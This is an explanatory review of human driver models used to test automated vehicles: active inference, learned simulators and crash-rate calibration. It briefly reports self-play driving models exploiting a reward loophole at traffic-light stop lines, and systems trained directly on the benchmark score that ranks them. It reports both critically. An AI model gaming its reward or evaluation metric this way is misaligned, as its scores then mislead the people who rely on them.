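The third test is the most informative, because Schumann and colleagues did not refit the model for it. They used a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada, in which participants approached a junction on a green light while another car turned right on red into their lane. Canadian rules allow this turn but require the turning driver to give way. In one version, the other car waited at the stop line and set off when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it crossed the line without stopping when the participant was about 1.5 seconds away.

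Each participant faced three such events, but people responded differently once they had learned to expect them. The researchers therefore used only each person's first event, which left 26 drivers per version, and compared them with 96 runs of the model. Like the drivers, the model avoided most collisions with the car that had stopped but often hit the one that had not. Both responded faster to the car that had not stopped, and the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'.

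The model hit the car that did not stop slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of the drivers in that version crashed without visibly reacting. They may have been distracted, and the model does not cover distraction.

With only 26 drivers, this test is too small to measure collision rates precisely. If the true rate were 50%, a sample of that size could easily give a rate from about 30% to 70%. The match in response times, and in the difference between the two versions, is better evidence because nobody had adjusted the model to produce either.

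### Where the human-like crashes come from

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time and repeated the tests.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Build-up of surprise | Much faster responses everywhere; most shallow incursions ended in a collision |
| Random variation in the other car's predicted motion | No collisions in the incursions or at the junction |
| Bias towards rule-following | Almost no collisions at the junction, but more in the shallow incursion |
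| Looming threshold | Earlier braking behind a distant car; little change elsewhere |
| Time to change pedals | Braking about 0.2 seconds earlier |
| Epistemic value | Almost no change |

Removing the build-up of surprise made the model worse at avoiding the shallow incursion because it reacted too early. The modelled driver braked before it was clear which side was safe, came to a stop, and then could not steer out of the way. But at the junction, the same change prevented every collision with the car that had not stopped.

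The collision rate also fell when the researchers let the modelled driver compare ten times as many plans, from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium incursion and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow one. Of the 22 people who faced the medium incursion, 86% crashed, so the more limited search matches human drivers much more closely. Even with the larger search, about half of the medium-incursion runs ended in a collision, which the researchers attribute to uncertainty and trust in the rules.

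This result explains the model's crashes better than people's. Nobody measured how many options the drivers in Leeds considered, and people probably do not choose by comparing 1,000 six-second plans. A driver who thinks of only two ways to avoid a crash, or one who freezes, might crash just as often. The simulations show that limited planning could be part of why people crash.

### How much the match proves

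Schumann and colleagues set 13 of the model's 26 main parameters by hand, usually trying three or four values for each, and took most of the others from earlier work. A good fit in the first two scenarios is unsurprising with so many parameters set by hand. Most parameters could change somewhat without affecting the fit much, but the rate at which surprise builds up and the penalty for a collision affected it strongly.

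The junction test used the same parameter values, but the researchers wrote the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario. For the junction, they specified that a car turning right on red should give way. When they removed the bias towards following that rule, the modelled driver avoided almost every collision and no longer behaved like human drivers, so the human-like result depends partly on a norm written for that scenario. The researchers say a general set of norms is feasible but would take more computation. Until someone builds one, a developer who wants to use the model at a roundabout will have to decide which rules drivers there expect others to follow.

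The modelled responses also varied less than those of real drivers. One set of parameters represents one driver, and surprise builds up without random noise. To fill a simulation with traffic, a developer would have to vary the parameters, but the three tests do not show which variations would produce a realistic population of drivers.

In all three tests, the other car followed its course whatever the driver did, and the modelled driver assumed that it would. This assumption is reasonable for a car that intrudes without warning, but it leaves out negotiation. The bus driver in Mountain View might have kept going to make Google's car wait, which the model cannot represent. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the model to two drivers who respond to each other.

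Four of the model's seven developers worked at Waymo, which paid for part of the research and uses the model as its ReD benchmark. Waymo says ReD can also represent how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. The three comparisons with people do not test this, because each begins with another driver doing something dangerous. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can run their own tests.

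### Is active inference doing the work?

Removing epistemic value barely changed the results, although expected free energy differs from an ordinary cost function because it combines goals with information. Schumann and colleagues say that without epistemic value their model would resemble model predictive control, a standard engineering method that repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out the first action. They attribute the small effect to how little drivers in these conflicts could do to find out where the other car would go. The size of the other penalties may also have contributed, since information is worth very little next to a collision penalty in the thousands.

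The collision model builds on an earlier model described in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*. The earlier model applies active inference to driving past an object that blocks the view and to dividing attention between the road and another task. In both cases, the driver must choose between making progress and acting to find out whether it is safe to proceed. The modelled driver chooses by minimising expected free energy, without separate rules for blocked views or glances.

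Schumann and colleagues argue that that earlier model would respond too quickly to a sudden hazard because it doesn't build up surprise over time. They kept its ability to seek information and report that epistemic value changes the collision model's behaviour when the view is limited. The strongest test of active inference would compare people with two versions of the model, one with epistemic value and one without, in situations where the two versions behave differently. The three collision tests could not do this because both versions behaved almost identically in them.

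Critics also object more broadly to the free energy principle, the claim that all self-organising systems minimise free energy. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* argues that the principle evades falsification and that "active inference" is a new name for ordinary feedback control. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says its supporters widely accept this.

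Supporters reply that specific models can still be wrong. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) separates the principle from theories such as active inference, which experiments could in theory support or refute. *Curious Inferences* addresses the puzzle of why a creature that avoids surprise does not stay in a dark room. It argues that such a creature also seeks information, and that different mathematical versions of free energy predict different behaviour. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects Byrnes's arguments but considers active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, though still useful in the way that Newtonian mechanics is.

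The supporters are right that a driver model with fixed parameters can fail, and this one did fail to reproduce how steering times varied. But the critics' worry about flexibility still applies to how researchers build such models. If a modelled driver behaves oddly, the designer can change what the driver prefers, and the new version will still be an active inference model.

In *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) extended the collision model to calculate a driver's arousal, or alertness. An earlier theory equated arousal with uncertainty about the current situation. In traffic, this would make a distant car more arousing than one about to hit the driver, because the driver can judge a nearby car's position more precisely. They therefore redefined arousal as uncertainty about whether a collision will happen. With this definition,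 arousal falls just before an unavoidable crash, because the outcome is no longer in doubt. They acknowledge that this seems wrong and that they have not compared the model's emotions with human data. Both definitions follow the theory's general idea, so only such a comparison could show which is better.

The three collision tests therefore support the model's mechanisms (delays, uncertainty, trust in rules and limited search) more than they support active inference itself. A different planner with the same mechanisms might match human behaviour equally well. This may not matter to a developer who only needs realistic behaviour.

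### A learned model in the same test

Schumann and colleagues also tested a machine-learned alternative, ADAPT, in the incursion scenario. Published in 2023 and trained on recorded traffic, ADAPT predicts the paths of several road users. It did not match human behaviour well. The researchers suggest that its training objective was too simple and that its training data contained too few critical situations.

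This is a fair warning that a model which predicts ordinary traffic well may not predict emergencies. It is much weaker evidence about learned models in general, since the researchers tested only one, a predictor designed for routine traffic, in one kind of conflict. They accept that learned models run faster and handle complicated road layouts better, and that one running in a closed loop might eventually replace their model. They also propose combining the two, with a learned model generating the possible futures of other cars and the active inference model choosing how the driver responds.

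## How do machine-learning models learn human driving from recordings?

To build a data-driven model, designers adjust the internal weights of a flexible function, usually a neural network, until its output resembles recorded driving. The model contains no equation for looming or risk. The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, and researchers developed most of the others to fix its faults.

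### Copying the recorded action

In behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a situation s (the road, the car's speed, the positions of other vehicles) with the action a that the driver took. Rahmani and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces:

```
L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( π_θ(s_i), a_i )
```

Here π_θ(s) is the model's action in situation s, θ stands for the weights, N is the number of examples, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the model's action and the driver's, often the square of that difference. If the driver braked at 2 m/s² and the model outputs 1.5 m/s², the squared difference is 0.25.

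A model can have a low average penalty and still drive badly. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s and turns the car half a degree too far to the left every half second. An open-loop test would show an error of at most 9 cm, but in a closed loop the errors add up:

| Time | Heading error | Distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5° | 0.09 m |
| 1 s | 1° | 0.26 m |
| 2 s | 2° | 0.87 m |
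| 4 s | 4° | 3.14 m |

After four seconds the car is in the next lane. Real errors vary in direction and partly cancel, but the model also becomes less accurate as the car drifts. People seldom drive a metre off centre while pointing out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model's own errors lead to is called covariate shift.

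*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measures the effect at a busy intersection in Frankfurt. A model trained open-loop collided in 1.43% of runs when it planned six seconds ahead and carried out the whole plan. It collided in 14.04% when it replanned every half second, each time from a position it had reached by itself. For a model trained in a closed loop, the collision rate rose only from 1.31% to 5.81%.

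Training on more recordings improves these models, but it is unclear how much data they can use before the gains level off. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the gains from adding data to behaviour cloning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers and found that results kept improving, including in closed-loop tests. They enlarged the model along with the data, which may explain much of the difference.

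### Inferring what the driver is after

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals behind the actions. It assumes that drivers tend to choose paths with a high reward, usually a weighted sum of features like the one in the mixed model that Siebinga and colleagues examined:

```
probability of path ∝ exp( θ1·φ1 + θ2·φ2 + … + θn·φn )
```

The weights θ can be calculated from recorded choices. Suppose a driver who catches up with a lorry either stays behind or changes lane. The driver changes lane 73% of the time when staying behind would mean slowing by 5 m/s, and 27% of the time when it would mean slowing by 2 m/s. Under the formula, a 73% share means that changing lane has a reward 1 point higher than staying, and a 27% share means it is 1 point lower. If each metre per second lost reduces the reward by x and a lane change reduces it by y, then 5x − y = 1 and 2x − y = −1, so x is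 0.67 and y is 2.33. The fitted model predicts that this driver will be equally likely to stay behind or change lane when staying would mean slowing by 3.5 m/s.

With many features and long paths, nobody can solve the equations by hand, so the algorithm simulates drives with the current weights and compares their average features with those of the recorded drives. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the differences. For example, if the simulated driver loses more speed than the real one, the algorithm increases the penalty for lost speed. It repeats the simulation and adjustment until the averages agree.

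A reward also applies in situations that the recordings lack. A simulated car that has drifted out of its lane can calculate that returning would raise its reward, even if no recorded driver ever had to return. But the designer has to choose the right features. If the driver in the example stayed behind some lorries because an exit was coming up, and no feature represents exits, the algorithm will wrongly infer that the driver dislikes changing lane. The mixed model, with only four features, failed Siebinga and colleagues' test on recorded traffic.

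### Training against a classifier

Adversarial imitation replaces the handwritten features with a second network, a classifier that learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving. The driver model earns a reward when the classifier labels its driving as human. If the simulated cars brake jerkily, the classifier learns to detect it, and the driver model must then learn to brake smoothly. Training alternates between the two networks, ideally until the classifier does no better than chance. Because the classifier judges whole drives that the model produced, training includes the situations that the model's own errors lead to.

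This kind of training is known to be unstable when a scene has many vehicles. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this instability to the way cars are penalised for interactions between other cars. For example, if one simulated car gives way correctly while two others nearby drive through each other, the classifier labels the scene as fake, and the car that gave way is penalised too. DecompGAIL therefore scores each car only on how it relates to the road and to its own neighbours, and ignores how those neighbours interact with one another. It then adds a share of the neighbours' rewards, weighted by distance, so that a car cannot score well by making nearby traffic behave strangely.

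### Motion as a vocabulary

Many leading traffic models now predict motion the way a language model predicts text. Their designers cut recorded paths into short pieces and group similar pieces into a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens, such as "5 m forward, turning slightly left". At each step, the network estimates the probability that each token is a vehicle's next motion. The simulator draws one token per vehicle, moves all the vehicles and feeds the new scene back into the network.

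The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that matches what the human driver did. If that probability was 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and if it was 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. This penalty suits choices between distinct actions. Suppose that buses in the same position as the one in Mountain View give way 40% of the time. A model trained on squared error would predict the average, which is light braking that few bus drivers would choose. A token model can have the bus brake properly in four runs out of ten and drive on in the other six.

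In Baniodeh and colleagues' version, each vehicle's token depends on everything that has happened so far but not on the other vehicles' tokens for the same step. Two cars can therefore start moving into the same gap at the same step, and one has to back off at the next.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes SMART-R1, a leading system with only 7 million parameters. It learned from about 487,000 Waymo scenes, each 9.1 seconds long. Its training starts with behaviour cloning on tokens, then adds two methods to reduce compounding errors.

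In closed-loop fine-tuning, the model drives through a recorded scene by itself. At each step, the procedure picks whichever of the model's most likely tokens ends closest to the human's path. The model therefore visits positions slightly off the recorded path and learns which token leads back to it.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the outcome of a whole simulated scene, so it can penalise collisions that a token-by-token comparison would miss. For SMART-R1, the reward is the realism score of Waymo's public simulation benchmark minus 0.77. Training therefore makes the tokens of a scene that scores 0.80 more likely and those of a scene that scores 0.75 less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, and a last round of closed-loop fine-tuning brings its behaviour back towards the recordings. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the same kind of reward. Both systems train on the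 score by which the benchmark ranks them, so a high rank is little evidence of how well they reproduce any aspect of driving that the score leaves out.

Token models can be small because driving seems to need more data per parameter than text does. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same training computation, the best language model is about 50 times as large as the best driving model. They suggest that a driving model needs many more examples for its training data to include enough of the less common situations.

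### Removing noise from whole paths

A diffusion model produces the paths of all vehicles together. During training, designers add random noise to recorded movements and teach the network to remove it. To simulate a scene, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps until plausible movements remain.

*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) trained a diffusion model on Waymo's recordings and on nuPlan, another large driving dataset. Most traffic models represent other road users as boxes and the road as lines. If a driver slows down because a hedge hides a side road, the data such a model uses include the slowing but not the hedge. AutoWorld therefore also learns from lidar, a laser scanner that measures the surfaces around the car. One network forecasts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, and the diffusion model uses this forecast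 to generate road users' movements.

AutoWorld's forecasts made the largest difference in nuPlan scenes where much was hidden from view. In those scenes, a diffusion model that used only paths had a collision rate of 58%. Adding lidar directly reduced it to 43%, and AutoWorld's forecasts reduced it to 15%. Over all nuPlan scenes, AutoWorld's collision rate was 8%, compared with about 24% for the best earlier model. Even 8% is far too high for estimating how often a vehicle under test would crash, because real driving scenes of a few seconds almost never end in a collision.

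AutoWorld and SMART-R1 score almost the same on Waymo's benchmark, so the choice between them depends more on the task. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes token models as stronger over long closed-loop runs and diffusion models as easier to steer towards a chosen kind of scene. Pei and colleagues add that diffusion models need more computation.

### Learning by driving among copies

In self-play, a model learns by trial and error in simulated traffic where the same model controls the other road users. It can do this without recorded driving, but it may then learn habits that work with its copies and not with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained such models on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They negotiated intersections without colliding, but they also ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other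 vehicles to cooperate, much as Google's car did in Mountain View.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, correct such habits with a small amount of recorded driving. They first clone a model from the recordings and then train a second model by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training loss has an extra term:

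```
loss = self-play loss + λ · D( cloned model ‖ self-play model )
```

D measures how far the two models' action probabilities differ, and λ sets how much weight this difference gets. If the cloned model has an 80% probability of waiting at a gap and the self-play model has a 20% probability, D is 0.83. If the self-play model's probability rises to 60%, D falls to 0.09. The self-play model can still act differently from the cloned one to avoid a crash.

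The model has 650,000 parameters. It trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then put it in control of one car among replayed traffic and counted the scenes with a collision that was its own fault. They did the same for a token model of the SMART type:

| Recorded driving used | Token model | Self-play with recordings |
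|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

The recordings also changed the driving style. Without them, the model finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with them, because reinforcement learning favours reaching the reward in as few steps as possible. The version with recordings also kept longer gaps and gave way more often. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the difference as optimising versus satisficing, the same distinction that Kolekar and colleagues built into the DRF's steering.

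The "30 minutes" figure somewhat understates how much the model depends on recorded traffic, since the starting positions and destinations in self-play also came from Waymo's recordings. The 30 minutes are paths of the recording vehicles, which are self-driving cars, so a computer or a professional safety driver may have done some of this "human" driving. Replayed traffic cannot react, so the test does not show how the model would interact with people. In the 200 hardest scenes, the model's at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

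*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large token model as the human reference. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no recorded driving for training. It generates starting positions and destinations from maps, and trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together on 32 data-centre graphics processors. It was slightly more realistic than Gigaflow, the best-known earlier system of this kind, but a version with the same rewards and movement rules for all three groups was less realistic than Gigaflow. Much of the human knowledge in SHRED therefore seems to come from its designers, who wrote rewards that make pedestrians wait at the kerb and cyclists keep to the side of the road.

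### Too few crashes to learn from

Human drivers crash about once in a million miles, according to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). The scenes used to train SMART-R1 total about 1,230 hours. If each scene had 20 vehicles moving at 20 mph, they would cover about half a million vehicle-miles, and the expected number of crashes would be about 0.5. Near-crashes are more common but still rare. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) counts about 7,000 in the 34 million miles of SHRP2, or one every 4,900 miles, while the TRB summary counts 2,705.

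Training a model to minimise its average error makes this worse. Suppose that one training moment in 100,000 is critical and that the model's error there is ten times the usual one. These moments then contribute about 0.01% of the total error, so improving the model's predictions for them barely lowers the average. This may have contributed to ADAPT's poor result in Schumann and colleagues' test.

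In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked what a learned model gets right and wrong near a crash. They simulated five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds for five hours each, using a model that the company Inverted AI had trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They compared the results with police records, which showed 0.33 to 2.67 crashes a year at each intersection.

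In five simulated hours at each intersection, the model produced no crashes at three intersections, one at the fourth and 27 at the fifth. Scaled up to a year, the last two counts come to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes. Real drivers would almost certainly have had none in five hours at either intersection. The zeros at the other three are little evidence that the model is accurate, because five hours is far too short to expect a crash even from a perfect model.

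The model's conflicts were much more realistic than its crashes. Liu and colleagues predicted crash rates by measuring how often the TTC fell to various low values and extrapolating to zero, the point of collision. When they did this for each simulated hour and averaged the results, the predictions fell within the statistical uncertainty of the police figures at all five intersections. When they pooled the hours, the predictions did so at three of the five. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year at one intersection) because they rest on only a few recorded crashes. Two rule-based models, one of them the IDM, gave no usable predictions with their standard settings. The learned model therefore seems to reproduce how people get into conflicts, but not how often or in what way they then fail to avoid a crash.

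### Matching the crash rate

Yan and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2023 with NeuralNDE, a simulation of a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in the state, and roadside sensors record every vehicle in it. NeuralNDE predicts the vehicles' next movements with a network of the type used in language models, aided by adversarial training. On its own, the network produces far too many crashes.

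NeuralNDE therefore checks each predicted movement for a conflict. If it finds one, it usually passes the movement to a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, which changes it into a safe one. With a small probability, it lets the dangerous movement go ahead. For example, if the first network produced 100 crashes for every real one, letting 1% of them through would match the real crash rate.

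In about 15,000 hours of simulation with NeuralNDE, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. NeuralNDE also closely reproduced the real mix of crash types and severities, the speeds and distances of ordinary driving, and how narrowly vehicles missed each other. An earlier simulation study (2021) had shown that tests in rule-based traffic can miss crashes. In 5 million short runs, an automated vehicle had no crashes among rule-based cars and 276 among cars modelled on recorded driving.

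The match in crash rate does not show that the model can predict crashes, because Yan and colleagues set the probability of letting a conflict through so that the crash rate and crash types would fit the records. They mention no such adjustment for near misses, so the agreement there is probably better evidence. The method also needs years of crash records for each site, so it cannot estimate the crash rate of an unbuilt road.

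Some of the work since then has relied less on learning for the crashes themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the IDM and a rule-based lane-changing model for ordinary traffic, and adds human errors at rates that reproduce five years of crashes in Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that even traffic that reproduces normal driving well may have the wrong rate of critical events. It calculates the frequency of each type of crash from the probabilities of the different errors:

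```
frequency of crash type k = Σ A(k,i) · p(i)
```

Here p(i) is the probability of error i, such as failing to notice a braking car, and A(k,i) is how much that error contributes to crash type k. The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. That is reasonable when one error is enough for a crash, but if a crash needs two drivers to make the same error at the same moment, doubling the probability would quadruple the crashes.

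*IntersectioNDE* (2025) uses a learned model, trained and tested on 23.6 hours of recordings from one urban intersection. It compares the speeds and closest distances in simulated traffic with those in real traffic. These recordings would be too short to check a crash rate if crashes happen only once in many thousands of kilometres.

### More weight on the rare moments

Designers can also give rare moments more weight in training. AutoWorld does this for motion. Most of the space around a car is static, so its forecasting network at first learned buildings and parked cars well and moving objects poorly. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues gave more weight to places where something changed, the overlap between predicted and real moving objects rose from 0.58 to 0.71, and the simulated traffic became slightly more realistic. However, the recordings contain plenty of moving objects. If a dataset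 has only five crashes, repeating each one a thousand times in training adds no new crashes, and the model may memorise those five.

Reweighting is more reliable in testing than in training. If a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter out of 10,000 and one in ten of these cut-ins ends in a crash, a tester would need about 100,000 simulated encounters to see one crash. The simulator can instead make the cut-in 1,000 times as common and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate stays the same, but a crash now happens about once in 100 encounters. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that this kind of method estimates crash rates as accurately as ordinary simulation and is faster by several orders of magnitude. However, if the driver model's original figure of one in 10,000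 is wrong, the estimated crash rate will be wrong too.

Another remedy is to generate critical scenes on purpose. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one simulated car towards a collision with the vehicle under test while discouraging all other collisions. The chosen car hit its target in 42% of scenes, compared with 36% for an earlier diffusion model, and other collisions fell from 24% to 7%. An added step favouring variety made the impact speeds and impact points much more diverse. Such scenes are useful for finding weaknesses in an automated vehicle, but they are not evidence of how people crash. The simulated car is made to aim for the other vehicle, whereas most real crashes happen because a driver noticed something too late or misjudged it.

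### Learned models with theory built in

A theory may supply a behaviour that the recordings lack. Rahmani and colleagues treat learned models that incorporate theories of attention, risk perception or vehicle physics as a separate family.

A physics-informed car-following model is a simple example. Its training penalises the network both for departing from the recorded driver and for departing from a formula such as the IDM:

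```
penalty = (a_model − a_recorded)² + λ · (a_model − a_IDM)²
```

In the earlier example, the IDM braked at 0.67 m/s² behind a slower car. If the recorded driver braked at 0.9 m/s² and λ is 0.5, the output with the lowest penalty is 0.82 m/s². Designers can still apply the second term where there are no recordings. The network then follows the IDM, which keeps it from doing anything absurd in unfamiliar situations. But the IDM doesn't react late, so a network that follows it doesn't either.

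Harth (2025), in *Development of Driver Behavior Models for Simulation-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, built human weaknesses into a learned model that controls only speed. The model has separate parts for perception, information processing and action, and it includes reaction time and anticipation. Harth trained it on separate datasets for different groups of drivers and used it in a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, with real traffic flows and traffic lights, to create critical situations for automated vehicles.

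Designers can also combine learning with risk. Jensen and colleagues learned the risk field itself, while *DRIFT* keeps the field separate from the learned part. In *DRIFT*, a diffusion model trained to imitate drivers proposes several movements for each vehicle. The simulator selects one, taking a risk limit into account, and repeats the process after a few steps. The limit can rule out movements that imitation alone would allow, but it can make the simulated traffic more human-like only if people limit risk in the same way.

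The EU-funded BERTHA project began in November 2023. *BEhavioural ReplicaTion of Human drivers for CCAM* (connected, cooperative and automated mobility), CORDIS's official report on the project's first 18 months, describes a survey of 4,689 drivers that yielded eight driving types. The planned driver model will rely mainly on Bayesian networks and will have modules for perception, cognition, emotional state and control of the car.

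A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with a probability attached to each dependence. Suppose 20% of drivers are tired, and an irregular heartbeat pattern appears in 60% of tired drivers and 30% of rested ones. Out of 100 drivers, 12 are tired and show the pattern, and 24 are rested and show it, so a driver who shows it has a one-in-three chance of being tired. Developers can inspect and correct each of these probabilities, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

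BERTHA has published little about validation. The CORDIS report mostly describes plans, including laboratory experiments, tests on real roads and about 1,000 simulated scenarios, with separate maps for development and testing. In March 2026, the project released its modules for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Connected Automated Driving's *Modelling holistic, personal, and cultural aspects of human driving* (2026), based on the project's press release, says the modules had been validated in real driving but gives no figures. CCAM's *BERTHA*, a later summary of the project, gives none either. The eight types come from a survey, and none of these three accounts reports whether people of different types drive differently.

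*Bayesian network approach to building an affective module* (Młynarczyk, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of BERTHA's model in detail, a network that estimates a driver's mental load and fatigue from heartbeat, breathing, age, sex and body mass index. Młynarczyk and colleagues used data from 17 people in a driving simulator, a sample they acknowledge is small, and report no test on anyone else. In one example, the network gives a 20-year-old woman with a fast breathing rate a 72% probability of high mental load, although the youngest participant was 24. The network estimates only the driver's mental state, so even a successful test of it would not show whether BERTHA's model brakes, steers or gives way as people do.

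## What does a good match to everyday driving data prove?

To calibrate a car-following model such as the IDM, researchers usually take a recording of one car following another. They let the car in front drive as recorded, put the model in control of the car behind, and compare the simulated gap with the real one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until the difference is as small as possible. The resulting parameters depend on how the researchers measure that difference.

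Suppose a simple driver model keeps a gap of 2 m plus the distance travelled in T seconds, and a recorded driver spends equal time at 10 m/s with a gap of 17 m and at 30 m/s with a gap of 62 m. These gaps imply a T of 1.5 seconds at the lower speed and 2 seconds at the higher one, but the model can have only one value of T.

| What the fit minimises | Fitted T | Simulated gap at 10 m/s | Simulated gap at 30 m/s |
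|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap error in metres | 1.95 s | 21.5 m | 60.5 m |
| Squared gap error as a share of the real gap | 1.70 s | 19 m | 53 m |
| Squared speed error | Any value | Depends on T | Depends on T |

An error in metres gives most weight to the long gaps of fast driving, so the relative error is probably better for simulating a traffic jam. The speed error cannot determine T in this example, because the follower ends up at the leader's speed whatever gap it keeps. Speeds vary in real driving, so they give a little information about T, but a model fitted only to speed can still get the gaps badly wrong.

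The fitted values also depend on who was driving and where. Testing a model on a later part of the same drive shows whether its equation describes that driver. Testing it on other drivers shows whether the fitted values work for them too, but only a test at another site can show whether they work on a different road. Different recordings can come from the same site. For example, highD has 60 recordings from only six locations.

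Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, found that a model can wrongly predict one road's driving patterns on another. They trained three prediction models on NGSIM recordings of two Californian motorways, US-101 and the more congested I-80. Drivers on US-101 changed lane more often when they were about to catch up with the car in front, while the rate of lane changes on I-80 was fairly steady. One model predicted a steady rate on US-101 too, although its training data included both roads.

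### Close to the human path, and in the next car

Prediction studies usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is calculated from the distance between the predicted and the actual position:

```
RMSE = √( average of distance² )
```

The RMSE weights a one-metre error the same in every direction, so it can give a predicted collision a better score than a harmless delay. On a motorway with 3.5 m lanes, two cars that are 1.8 m wide and centred in neighbouring lanes have 1.7 m between them, so a predicted path that drifts 1.7 m sideways hits the car alongside. A prediction that stays in its lane but runs 0.2 seconds late at 30 m/s is usually harmless, but its error is 6 m.

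Srinivasan and colleagues compared the RMSE of their three models with how well each reproduced particular behaviours. Each model used three seconds of driving to predict the next five. At five seconds ahead, the RMSE was 4.5 m for CSP-LSTM, a neural network, and 5.6 m for IPBT, which adjusts its predictions when the predicted paths collide. It was 6.2 m for BIP-KM, which predicts each vehicle's path as if the others were not there.

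All three models almost perfectly reproduced who went first at a merge (r² above 0.99). BIP-KM did this without taking the other vehicles into account, so a model can pass this test without representing how drivers yield to one another. Whoever is clearly ahead a few seconds before the merge nearly always goes first, so a model only needs to predict that each car will keep moving much as it was.

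The models did worse when motorway drivers changed lanes near a merging car, a move that sometimes makes room for it. CSP-LSTM had the lowest RMSE but predicted the fewest of these lane changes on both roads. This would be expected if most drivers stay in their lane, because a model that never predicts a lane change would then have only a few large errors in its average.

The evidence that the models missed courtesy itself is weaker. On US-101, real drivers changed lane significantly more often when they and the merging car were due to arrive within a second of each other (p = 0.037), and none of the models reproduced this difference. But the researchers ran ten tests for it, at five time intervals on each of two roads, and found it only once. If the tests were independent, there would be a 31% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck.

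They also used only each model's most likely path, which can hide behaviour that the model predicts correctly. If every driver in some situation has a 30% chance of changing lanes, the most likely path is always to stay in lane, so a model with exactly the right probabilities would appear to predict no lane changes.

Srinivasan and colleagues also counted how often a predicted car came within 0.3 m of another vehicle. This generally happened more often with the models than with real drivers, though both rates were below 1%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not move away, so some of these near-collisions might not happen in a closed loop.

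### The Waymo challenge

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark launched in 2023, compares the recording with many simulated futures instead of one. An entrant's simulator receives the map and about one second of a recorded scene, then produces 32 different eight-second continuations for up to 128 road users. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains the idea behind the scoring: if a simulator reproduces the real range of behaviour, what people did in the recording should be likely among its continuations.

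If a recorded car is travelling at 9 m/s and a quarter of its simulated speeds fall in the narrow range containing 9 m/s, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.25. Collisions are a yes-or-no measure, so if the recorded car does not crash but 2 of its 32 simulated versions do, the recorded outcome has a likelihood of 30/32, or about 0.94.

The realism score is a weighted average of ten such measures. Pei and colleagues give the weights for 2025 and the results of their own model, SMART-R1:

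| Measure | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Distance to the nearest road user or object | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 |

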